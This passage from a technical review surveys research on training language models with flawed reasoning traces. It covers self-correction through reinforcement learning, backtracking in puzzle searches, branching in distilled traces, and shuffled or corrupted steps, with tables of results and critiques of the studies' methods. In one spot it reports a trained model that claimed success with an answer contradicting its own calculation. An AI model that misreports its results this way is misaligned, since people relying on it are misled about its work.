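The kind of correction may be just as important. When an iGSM model withdraws a quantity it can't compute yet, it has ruled out one wrong option and can choose another. A model that withdraws a wrong sum, however, has to do the same sum again, and knowing that 106252 is wrong hardly narrows down the answer. This would explain why models doing multiplication so often recognized an error but failed to correct it, but nobody has compared the two kinds of error with the same model and the same amount of data.

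### Training on a model's own mistakes

Training on the model's own mistakes might fix the mismatch, but *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that those mistakes stop matching the ones the model makes as training changes it. The researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt each MATH problem twice, telling it between attempts that there might be an error. One method, Pair-SFT, fine-tuned the model on its own wrong answers paired with right ones. As training continued, the model got better at correcting the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

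The same happened with programming. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when Gemini revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

Kumar and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, so that the model always trains on the mistakes it currently makes. But the model could earn just as much reward by improving its first attempt and repeating it as the second. Their method, SCoRe, first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. The table gives the results on MATH, as percentages of all problems.

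| Training | Right at first attempt | Right at second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

SCoRe mostly taught the model when to keep its first answer. A second attempt lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of that difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The SCoRe model had fewer wrong answers left to correct, though, and it corrected 14.5% of them, compared with about 10% for the original.

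In Reflective Recovery (2026), Chen and colleagues avoid reinforcement learning. They have a model attempt each of 3,000 difficult mathematics problems eight times. They cut each failed attempt off halfway, sample five new continuations from the same model and train only on the continuations that reach the right answer. They test this on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and compare it with fine-tuning on the model's ordinary successful traces, using 6,000 traces in each case. The table gives accuracy in percent.

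| Model and benchmark | Before | Successful traces | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 37.5 |
| 7B, Minerva Math | 37.6 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 34.4 | 35.0 | 36.5 |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| 14B, Minerva Math | 43.8 | 47.4 | 50.7 |
| 14B, LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 53.1 | 55.3 |

Training on recoveries gave better results throughout, even on LiveCodeBench, which tests programming. But recoveries come only from problems the model failed at least once, whereas successful traces can also come from problems it always solves, so the advantage may partly come from harder training problems. A fairer comparison would also have included training on continuations of successful attempts, with their first halves masked.

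Chen and colleagues also report that recoveries prevent the decline they saw when they added more successful traces. As the dataset grew from 8,000 to 10,000 successful traces, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 35.3% to 30.0%. Yet accuracy also fell with recoveries from the first round of sampling, from 40.0% to 33.3%. It rose, from 37.7% to 43.3%, only when the data included a second round, made from failed recovery attempts.

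Training on a model's own mistakes can also do harm if the training target after them is poor. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every point in it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) applied this to problems that a capable student was failing. The student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy on other problems fell, probably because the teacher often continues the error when given a wrong opening. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by discarding continuations that end in a wrong answer.

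### Reinforcement learning from flawed openings

Reinforcement learning can also start partway through a faulty solution. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts training from the beginnings of a model's rare failed solutions to problems it has nearly mastered, and reports that this improves recovery from misleading early steps.

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) instead used openings written by GPT-4o-mini, each a single step with one error. Qwen3-4B had to continue from these openings and received a reward only for the right final answer, so it found its own way to recover from the inserted errors. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 100 problems, with and without a flawed opening.

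| Training | Ordinary problems | Flawed openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning without flawed openings | 41 | 19 |
| With calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| With reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| With both kinds | 41 | 24 |

The 5-point advantage on flawed openings is only slightly larger than each figure's standard error of about 4 points, and Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that it may be due to chance. They tested the models only on errors written by GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show whether the training helps a model with its own errors.

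### Training only on the final check

Distilled traces contain another kind of mistake, which the teacher makes while working and often corrects later. In *Model Sees but Does Not Learn*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Jang, Lee and colleagues masked everything before the last point where the teacher checks its work. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find this point in DeepSeek-R1's traces and marked it with "Wait!". Their training set had 12,000 traces masked this way and 8,000 unmasked traces that contained no check. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B in percent.

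| Training | GSM8K | MATH | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 46.5 | 28.2 |
| Full traces | 78.2 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| From the final check onward | 83.1 | 71.3 | 58.7 |
| Full traces, then GRPO | 80.7 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| From the final check onward, then GRPO | 87.3 | 74.9 | 62.7 |

Jang and colleagues attribute the gain to the model no longer learning the teacher's mistakes. But their mask also removes all the correct steps before the final check, so the gain may have another cause. They found, for example, that masking left the model less certain about its early steps, which gives GRPO a wider range of solutions to draw on. Masking only the false steps in the same traces would show whether the mistakes were harmful.

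## Search traces with dead ends and backtracking

Some of the errors that Wu and colleagues inserted into Sudoku traces were guesses that broke no rule. A wrong guess of this kind is a dead end, a legal move that doesn't lead to the goal.

Most experiments on dead ends use Countdown, a number puzzle from the television show of the same name. The player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the given numbers to reach a target. In the search below, the target is 16 and the numbers are 96, 11, 78 and 22. It is shortened from an example in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025).

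```
96 - 78 = 18         left: 11, 22, 18
    22 - 11 = 11     left: 18, 11
        18 - 11 = 7      not 16
        18 + 11 = 29     not 16
  back to 11, 22, 18
    18 - 11 = 7      left: 22, 7
        22 - 7 = 15      not 16
        22 + 7 = 29      not 16
  back to 11, 22, 18
    22 / 11 = 2      left: 18, 2
        18 - 2 = 16      goal
```

Every equation here is true. A checker could reject an arithmetic error such as 96 − 78 = 28 as soon as it appeared. The step 22 − 11 = 11 is correct, but the numbers it leaves can't make 16, and the solver learns this only by trying them. The solver must then return to the right earlier state. In iGSM retry data, the retraction comes immediately after the wrong opening, so the model never has to work out how far to go back.

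Removing the two failed branches from the search leaves three lines: 96 − 78 = 18, 22 ÷ 11 = 2 and 18 − 2 = 16. A developer can train a model on the full search or on these three lines.

### Full searches and finished solutions

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 250-million-parameter models from scratch on 500,000 Countdown problems. One model learned from optimal solutions, and the other from searches generated by simple programs. The programs used twelve strategies, some of which follow one branch to its end before trying another (depth-first search), while others extend several branches side by side (breadth-first search). Only 57% of the searches found a solution, so the search model saw about 285,000 solved problems, compared with 500,000 for the other model.

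Gandhi and colleagues then improved the search model with two methods, STaR and APA. For STaR, they had the model attempt training problems, then fine-tuned the original model on the successful attempts. With APA, a reinforcement learning method, they rewarded correct and short searches. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | New sets of numbers | New targets as well |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal solutions | 25.7 | – |
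| Searches | 51.3 | 49.0 |
| Searches, then STaR | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| Searches, then APA | 56.5 | 54.2 |

APA also reduced arithmetic errors from 2.2 to 0.7 per search. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems whose recorded search had failed, although another of the twelve strategies might have solved some of them. They solved about 4% of the problems that none of the twelve strategies could solve.

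STaR discards a model's failed searches. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a method that instead inserts steps of the optimal solution into these searches and has the model continue from there. The resulting traces stay close to what the model would write on its own.

The search model was twice as accurate as the solution model (51.3% versus 25.7%) partly because it got more attempts. It visited 75 states on average in a successful search, while the solution model had one try. A fairer test would give both models the same amount of computation.

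### One long search or many short attempts

Qin and colleagues ran that test with models of 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. The backtracking model trained on depth-first searches. The direct model trained on the same kind of trace with the failed branches removed, and only on problems that the search had solved. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one search of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model sampled many separate solutions and succeeded if any of them was right. Qin and colleagues estimated the computation as

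$$\text{cost} = N L \left( cT + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \right)$$

Here *N* is the number of samples, *L* the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens per sample, *d* the width of the model and *c* the fixed work per token in each layer. The second term grows with the square of the length because each token attends to all the earlier ones. For the Countdown model, one search of 4,096 tokens takes as much compute as about 23 solutions of 256 tokens (5,888 tokens in total).

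With equal compute, the direct model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku, partly because the searches used for training differed in quality. The depth-first program solved only 57% of the Countdown problems, and the backtracking model, trained to imitate its searches, solved 102 of 200 test problems. Backtracking models of up to 144 million parameters did no better. The direct model didn't have to follow the program's search order and found most of its solutions within ten samples. On Sudoku, the program solved almost every board, so its searches were worth imitating, and larger backtracking models kept improving.

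The Countdown searches were also wordier than necessary. Qin and colleagues left out the last step of each branch, so the model had to do it internally. It then solved 124 of the 200 problems, about as many as the direct model.

The games also differ in depth. Combining four numbers takes three operations, whereas the Sudoku boards had around 60 empty cells. If a model makes the right choice half the time, it gets three choices in a row right once in 8 attempts, but 20 in a row only about once in a million. A search that backtracked immediately after each wrong choice would need two tries per choice on average, or 40 tries for 20 choices. Real searches backtrack later, so they save less, but they still keep the good part of an attempt, whereas a separate sample would start from scratch.

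Qin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the depth. When they chained two Countdown problems together, the direct model's lead shrank, and it disappeared at some budgets. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, though the results at 17 million were unclear.

The comparison assumes that checking an answer takes no compute, which is nearly true for these puzzles. When majority voting selected the direct model's Countdown answer, extra samples barely improved its results.

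Reinforcement learning changed the result on Countdown. After training with GRPO, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the problems, more than the program it had learned from, and its searches became less like the program's. The direct model became much better on its first attempt, solving 82 of 200 problems, but its samples became so similar that further attempts added little.

### Dead ends that the solver can't foresee

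In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) built a task in which no solver can go straight to the answer, as a strong enough one could in Countdown or Sudoku. The model has to find a path through a network but is given only the moves available from its current position, with no information about which lead to dead ends. For each failed branch, a program adds a training example of returning to the point where the branch left a workable path.

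Qwen3-0.6B solved 76.5% of these problems after training that included failed branches, and 3.8% after training on successful paths alone. On 4×4 Sudoku of mixed difficulty, a larger Qwen3 model improved from 65% to 82%. Part of that gain came from repeated rounds of exploration and training, since fresh copies fine-tuned once on the collected data reached only 69 to 74%.

On Blocksworld, where the model plans how to restack blocks, accuracy rose from 29% to 50%. Nearly 700 tasks were solved only by the model trained on failed branches, and backtracking helped with only about 11% of them. Most of the improvement therefore came from better forward moves. Zhang and colleagues' protein models similarly gained mainly from better first attempts.

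More training on failures didn't help further. When Beresnev and colleagues trained the model for three passes on the failed branches instead of one, its backtracks on Sudoku became more accurate, but it usually solved fewer puzzles.

### How many backtracks to include

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of detours in the training traces. In each detour, the trace enters a wrong branch, returns to the last valid decision and continues. They fine-tuned models on traces with a fixed number of detours, then applied reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used ARC-1D, where the model infers a rule from examples of how one row of numbers changes into another. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

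| Task and model | No backtracks | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| ARC-1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| ARC-1D, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama 3.2 3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
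| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama 3.2 3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracks. Three tasks are weak evidence for this, especially since the untrained 3B Qwen model did almost equally badly on ARC-1D and Countdown, solving 1.8% and 0.4%. The two zeros on Sudoku also suggest that unstable training explains some of the differences. The Countdown result is the best supported, because one backtrack was best for all three models and again for the newer Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one backtrack and 35.2% with none.

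A model trained on examples with one backtrack can backtrack more than once in its answers. The average Countdown output was 109 tokens when the training examples had no backtracks and 796 when they had one, so the latter model probably backtracked many times per problem. Examples with one backtrack may be enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

A small test on MATH gave a similar result, though it used errors rather than dead ends. A stronger model rewrote the reference solutions to include one mistake and a recovery, and Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 25.7%.

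### Failed searches with good habits

Cai and colleagues also tested whether the traces have to be right. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of eight tasks by reinforcement learning, collected its traces, and sorted them by whether their answers were right. They then fine-tuned fresh copies on either the right or the wrong traces before a new round of reinforcement learning. Right and wrong traces helped or hurt on the same tasks, except for the 7B model on Countdown, where the results were only 3 points apart.

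They suggest that a trace in the right format is enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but their next test contradicts this. They took their best backtracking data and paired each question with the trace and answer from another question. This kept the format intact, but the traces, unlike failed attempts at the right question, no longer worked on that question's numbers. Reinforcement learning then made almost no progress. One resulting model still wrote that it was going back to an earlier step, then reported success with an answer that used one number twice and didn't match its own calculation.

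In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied which reasoning habits help a model improve through reinforcement learning. After the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 3B about 30%. Qwen already tended to check results and abandon failing approaches before this training, while Llama rarely did. The researchers therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces with behaviors chosen from verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these traces before reinforcement learning.

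With this preparation, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Preparation with empty traces, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at roughly 30 to 35%, so longer outputs alone didn't explain the gain. Llama did as well as with correct traces when every preparation trace showed the same behaviors but ended in a wrong answer. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues conclude that the behaviors matter more than correctness.

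In Countdown, however, a search can consist entirely of true equations and legal moves and still miss the target. The experiment selected traces by their final answers, so it shows that a model can learn to search from unsuccessful searches, but not that false steps would be harmless. In the original Stream of Search data, 43% of the searches also failed.

Llama can also learn these behaviors from text other than Countdown traces. The researchers selected mathematical web pages that showed the behaviors, had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, Llama again matched Qwen. Rewritten pages with few of the behaviors helped little.

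### Too many branches

Evidence from distillation is less favorable to detours. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems and kept only traces with correct answers. All four student models did better on average with the gpt-oss traces, even though they fitted the R1 traces more closely in training.

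A third of R1's steps proposed a new approach, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. After proposing an approach, R1 proposed another without developing the first 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Students learned to do the same and sometimes returned to ideas they had already abandoned. Randomly deleting 10% of the steps from each trace clearly hurt results with gpt-oss traces but did little harm with R1 traces, which suggests that many of R1's steps were unnecessary.

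Li and colleagues then ranked the R1 traces by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", and trained on subsets of them. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in percent.

| Training traces | AIME 2025 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All R1 traces | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| R1, least branching half | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| R1, most branching half | 52.3 | 56.2 |
| R1, without the longest 20% | 46.9 | 54.5 |
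| gpt-oss traces | 58.9 | 62.7 |

Removing the longest traces hurt performance, so length wasn't the problem. But long traces tend to belong to hard problems, and the word count may also favor some kinds of problem over others. A second filter reduces this concern by comparing R1's trace with the gpt-oss trace for the same problem. Removing the 10% of R1 traces with the most extra steps relative to gpt-oss raised the average score by 1.5 points. Branching can't be the whole explanation, since even training on the least branching half of the traces closed less than half of the average gap to gpt-oss.

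Reasoning that continues after a trace has found the answer can also make the trace less useful for training. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to delete the reasoning that followed once the answer had enough support. Fine-tuning on the shortened traces worked better than fine-tuning on the full ones. Over the course of the deleted passages, an evaluating model's uncertainty about the answer increased.

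The timing of revisions may help to separate useful detours from wasteful ones. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems and found that late bursts of backtracking, as distinct from isolated repairs, were more common in traces with wrong answers. This is only a correlation, because a hard problem can cause both the bursts and the wrong answer.

The Countdown and distillation results are compatible if a detour's value depends on whether it produces information. Each failed branch in the Countdown example ends in a number other than 16, which rules out a combination and gives the model a reason to go back. When R1 drops a proposal without working it out, it hasn't ruled anything out, but the student still learns to write such proposals.

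Training after the imitation stage also matters. In Cai and colleagues' experiments and in the priming study, imitation was followed by reinforcement learning, which could strengthen useful habits and weaken the rest. When models in the priming study had been taught backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and backward reasoning together, reinforcement learning strengthened the first two while the others faded. Li and colleagues tested their student models straight after fine-tuning, so later reinforcement learning might have removed some of the habits the models inherited from R1.

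## Changing the numbers, keywords or order of steps in long traces

A student model trained on a reasoning model's long traces could be learning the calculations, the habit of doubting and retrying, or the order of the steps. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered these features one at a time and measured how much less the student learned. They concluded that the structure of the traces matters, rather than their content.

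The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size that gives short answers. The student trained on 4,618 traces that reach correct answers to difficult mathematics problems. Each trace has a long section of thoughts followed by a short, tidy solution.

### Six kinds of damage

Li and colleagues had another model split the traces into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, included a check or changed direction. A trace for the baker problem (4 trays of 6 rolls, 9 sold, the rest in bags of 3) that at first leaves out the sale would have three steps.

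| Change | Thoughts | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 ÷ 3 = 8 bags. / But 9 are sold, so 24 − 9 = 15, and 15 ÷ 3 = 5. / Wait, let me check: 5 × 3 = 15, and 15 + 9 = 24. | – |
| Wrong answer | 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 ÷ 3 = 8 bags. / But 9 are sold, so 24 − 9 = 18, and 18 ÷ 3 = 6. / Wait, let me check: 6 × 3 = 18. | One result and whatever follows from it |
| Random digits | 4 × 1 = 24, and 83 ÷ 3 = 8 bags. / But 5 are sold, so 24 − 9 = 70, and 15 ÷ 6 = 5. / Wait, let me check: 5 × 3 = 42, and 15 + 9 = 21. | Agreement between the numbers |
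| Keywords removed | 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 ÷ 3 = 8 bags. / 9 are sold, so 24 − 9 = 15, and 15 ÷ 3 = 5. / 5 × 3 = 15, and 15 + 9 = 24. | The announcement of the correction and the check |
| Step deleted | 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 ÷ 3 = 8 bags. / Wait, let me check: 5 × 3 = 15, and 15 + 9 = 24. | The source of the 5 |
| Step inserted | 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 ÷ 3 = 8 bags. / But the triangle is isosceles, so the angle is 40°. / Wait, let me check: 5 × 3 = 15, and 15 + 9 = 24. | The source of the 5, and relevance |
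| Steps shuffled | Wait, let me check: 5 × 3 = 15, and 15 + 9 = 24. / But 9 are sold, so 24 − 9 = 15, and 15 ÷ 3 = 5. / 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 ÷ 3 = 8 bags. | The reason for each step |

When Li and colleagues deleted, inserted or shuffled steps, they did not change the solution that follows the thoughts. In the shuffled example, the thoughts end on the rejected answer, 8, but the solution gives 5.

### What each change cost

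The table gives the student's accuracy in percent. The average also includes MATH-500 (a sample of the MATH problems) and the 2023 AMC (an easier competition than the AIME).

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.7 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Unaltered | 40.0 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 30.0 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| Random digits, 50% | 36.7 | 55.0 | 64.2 |
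| Random digits, 70% | 30.0 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| Random digits, 100% | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| All keywords removed | 33.3 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
| Steps deleted, 33% | 23.3 | 57.7 | 62.3 |
| Steps deleted, 67% | 26.7 | 48.1 | 53.5 |
| Steps deleted, 100% | 13.3 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| Steps inserted, 33% | 33.3 | 57.2 | 63.7 |
| Steps inserted, 67% | 20.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 |
| Steps inserted, 100% | 10.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 |
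| Steps shuffled, 33% | 33.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| Steps shuffled, 67% | 26.7 | 47.6 | 57.2 |
| Steps shuffled, 100% | 23.3 | 49.1 | 56.1 |

Li and colleagues report an average of 56.7 for the untrained student, but its four scores average 54.2. Compared with 54.2, training on fully shuffled traces still helped slightly.

Training on unaltered traces raised the score by 12 points. Training only on traces with wrong answers reduced that gain by 3.2 points, about a quarter. Most of the loss comes from the AIME, where 10 points is three problems out of 30. Yu and colleagues found a smaller loss in a larger comparison.

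Replacing digits with random ones did little harm as long as some of the originals remained. When 70% were replaced, the correct digit still appeared 37% of the time, more often than any other, as in Havrilla and Iyer's addition traces. The student model could also already do arithmetic and read the correct numbers in the question. When all the digits were replaced, they carried no information, and accuracy fell to 2.7%.

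Removing all the reflection phrases, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify", lowered the score by 3.3 points. Removing only a fifth of them lowered it by 4.0 points and removing half lowered it by 0.4, so differences of this size are probably noise. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Deleting steps made the student's answers shorter and worse. With all the thoughts deleted, it learned only from the tidy solutions and did worse than with no training. With two thirds of the steps deleted, it wrote about nine times as many tokens as the untrained student and used far more reflection phrases, but was no more accurate. Li, Xi and colleagues found that deleting steps from R1's traces did their students little harm, and suggest that moderate trimming of exploratory steps may even help a student focus on the main line of reasoning.

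Inserting steps from other problems kept the traces long, so length can't explain the damage. The student learned to write "Case 2" without a "Case 1" and to propose a different approach without having tried a first one.

After shuffling, every step still belonged to the right problem, but the student's answers again referred to calculations it had never made. They also grew longer, from about 13,000 to 18,000 tokens on the AIME. Over 92% of the answers began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The student may have learned this from the shuffled traces. These were cut where the reasoning changed direction, so most steps after the first probably began with such a word. In a trace with 13 steps, random shuffling would put one of the 12 later steps first about 92% of the time.

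### Removing the doubt itself

Deleting the word "Wait" from a trace leaves the check that follows it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tried to remove the doubt as well as the word. They told five models to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, collected 800 correct traces from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own traces. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 43.3% for a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 50.0% to 30.0% for its 7B counterpart.

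A separate test blocked nine words, including "wait" and "maybe", while two distilled models generated answers. Accuracy fell by only about 10%, and the answers sometimes contained other expressions of doubt.

Doubt therefore seems to matter more than the words that usually express it, but the fine-tuning experiment has no control group trained on 800 traces with the doubt left in. The models could also solve all 800 problems without hesitating, so the problems may have been too easy to teach them when to check.

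### Why order matters

The student learns to predict each step from the question and the steps before it, so the order of the steps determines what information it can use. In the ordinary order, the baker's 15 ÷ 3 = 5 follows a line that gives the 15. If the check comes first, the student has to predict "5 × 3 = 15" from the question alone, which means solving the whole problem before writing anything. In a random order, a step that needs one earlier step comes after it only half the time, and a step that needs three comes after all of them a quarter of the time.

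In *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, An, Imani and colleagues (2024) describe two effects of a bad order. The model can't use a helpful step that comes later, because it is trained to predict each token only from the ones before it. It may also wrongly learn to treat a misplaced step as a reason for the steps that follow it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 short proofs in propositional logic, either in their original order or reversed. The better order raised the proof success rate by 11%. Multiplication traces gave the same ranking.

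The textbook order of steps isn't always the best order for learning. To show that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive, a textbook might first write it as x² + 4x + 4 + 1, then as (x + 2)² + 1, and only then mention that squares are never negative. An and colleagues recommend stating the fact about squares first, because it explains why anyone would split the 5 into 4 + 1.

### Structure against content

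The slogan is based on comparing unequal amounts of damage. Changing 70% of the digits leaves the words, the operations and more than a third of the digits intact, while shuffling all the steps removes all information about their order. When Li and colleagues altered only a third of the steps, performance fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as it did with the milder changes to content.

The ranking reverses at full strength. Accuracy was 2.7% after training on traces with all digits randomized and 56.1% after training on fully shuffled traces. This comparison isn't fair either, because the shuffled traces kept their correct solutions. Li and colleagues don't say whether they also randomized the digits in the solutions, but accuracy so far below the untrained student's suggests that they did.

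The structural changes also alter content. A step from a geometry problem brings in irrelevant facts, and a shuffled step appears without the numbers it refers to. The random digits are local errors, and the experiment doesn't include propagated errors, which did the most harm in arithmetic traces.

A sound structure isn't enough by itself. Li and colleagues also trained the student on ordinary short solutions, which have no scrambled steps or random numbers, and its average fell to 43.8%, slightly below the result for traces made entirely of inserted steps. Short solutions leave out the attempts, checks and changes of plan found in long traces, and a student of this kind hardly ever writes these before training.

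The data better support the narrower conclusion that a student already able to calculate mainly learns from these traces which steps to take and when. This fits a LoRA test in which students trained on 7,000 QwQ traces with a small LoRA update did as well on average as students with all their weights trained. LoRA had failed to teach corrections on iGSM, so learning from the long traces probably required less new skill.

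Li and colleagues published the paper at a conference in November 2025 as *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. In this version, they dropped the slogan from the title, left out the result for 100% random digits, and warned that conclusions from a few thousand traces may not hold for large-scale distillation.

### Conclusions before their derivations

Shuffled traces confuse people too, so they can't show whether a student model needs the same order as a human reader. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, rewrote traces so that people could still read them but student models would learn poorly from them. Their purpose was commercial. A company that shows its model's reasoning to users also gives competitors training data, so many companies show only summaries.

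GPT-4o moved each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that led to it, and removed self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Let's think". The baker's trace would begin with the conclusion that 15 rolls are left, followed by the reasoning. Most of the 31 survey respondents found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals, but student models trained on the rewritten traces did consistently worse than those trained on the originals. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

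| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.8 | 63.7 |

More data didn't make up for the rewriting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached only 43.6% with 114,000 rewritten traces, compared with 49.9% with 17,000 originals.

Ding and colleagues explain that a reader can accept a conclusion and wait for the argument, but a model that states the conclusion first has to produce it before doing the work. This is compatible with An and colleagues' advice to state the key fact first, because a model can recall that squares are never negative without deriving it, but has to calculate how many rolls a baker in a word problem has left.

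The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the same rewrite also removed the self-talk. Judging by Li and colleagues' keyword test, removing the self-talk could account for a few points. In one published example, the sentence that moved to the front only states the goal of the problem and requires no calculation.

### Reading an answer from a shuffled trace

Order matters far less once a trace has been written. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three models write traces, shuffled the lines or words, and gave each trace back to the model that wrote it. The prompt ended with "Thus, the answer is" or, for programming, the start of a block of code, so the model had to answer immediately. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 2025 AIME and on CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems.

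| Task and model | Intact | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME, gpt-oss-120b | 91.3 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 4.0 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| CodeElo, OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9 | 46.3 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| CodeElo, gpt-oss-120b | 50.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
| CodeElo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 27.2 | 0.0 |

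Shuffling lines lowered AIME scores by less than half a point, but two of the models lost 7 to 10 points on programming. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that shuffling lowers scores by less than half a point in every domain. The lines of a program have to be put back in order, while shuffling doesn't change an AIME answer because it is a single number.

The models were partly finding the answer in the trace, since a finished trace often states it several times. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the answer, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the AIME fell from 91.3% to 73.3%, and to 71.3% when they also shuffled the lines. The model could therefore often complete the last step from the remaining lines, whatever their order. Inserting a false answer three times as often as the true one had no effect on the unshuffled traces, so the model wasn't simply choosing the most frequent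 candidate.

These results are consistent with the damage from training on shuffled steps, because a model reading a finished trace can use any line, wherever it appears, while a model writing a trace can use only the lines it has written so far. Wang, Min and colleagues' scrambled demonstrations did harm for a similar reason, since the model had to write a new trace in the style of the examples.

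Chen and colleagues suggest that models might eventually write the steps of a trace in parallel, but acknowledge that they tested only the reading of answers. A step that needs another step's result would still have to wait for it. Training on disordered traces also hurts performance on synthetic problems. On iGSM, Puduppully and colleagues found that models trained on heavily shuffled traces did far worse on longer problems than models trained on clean traces.

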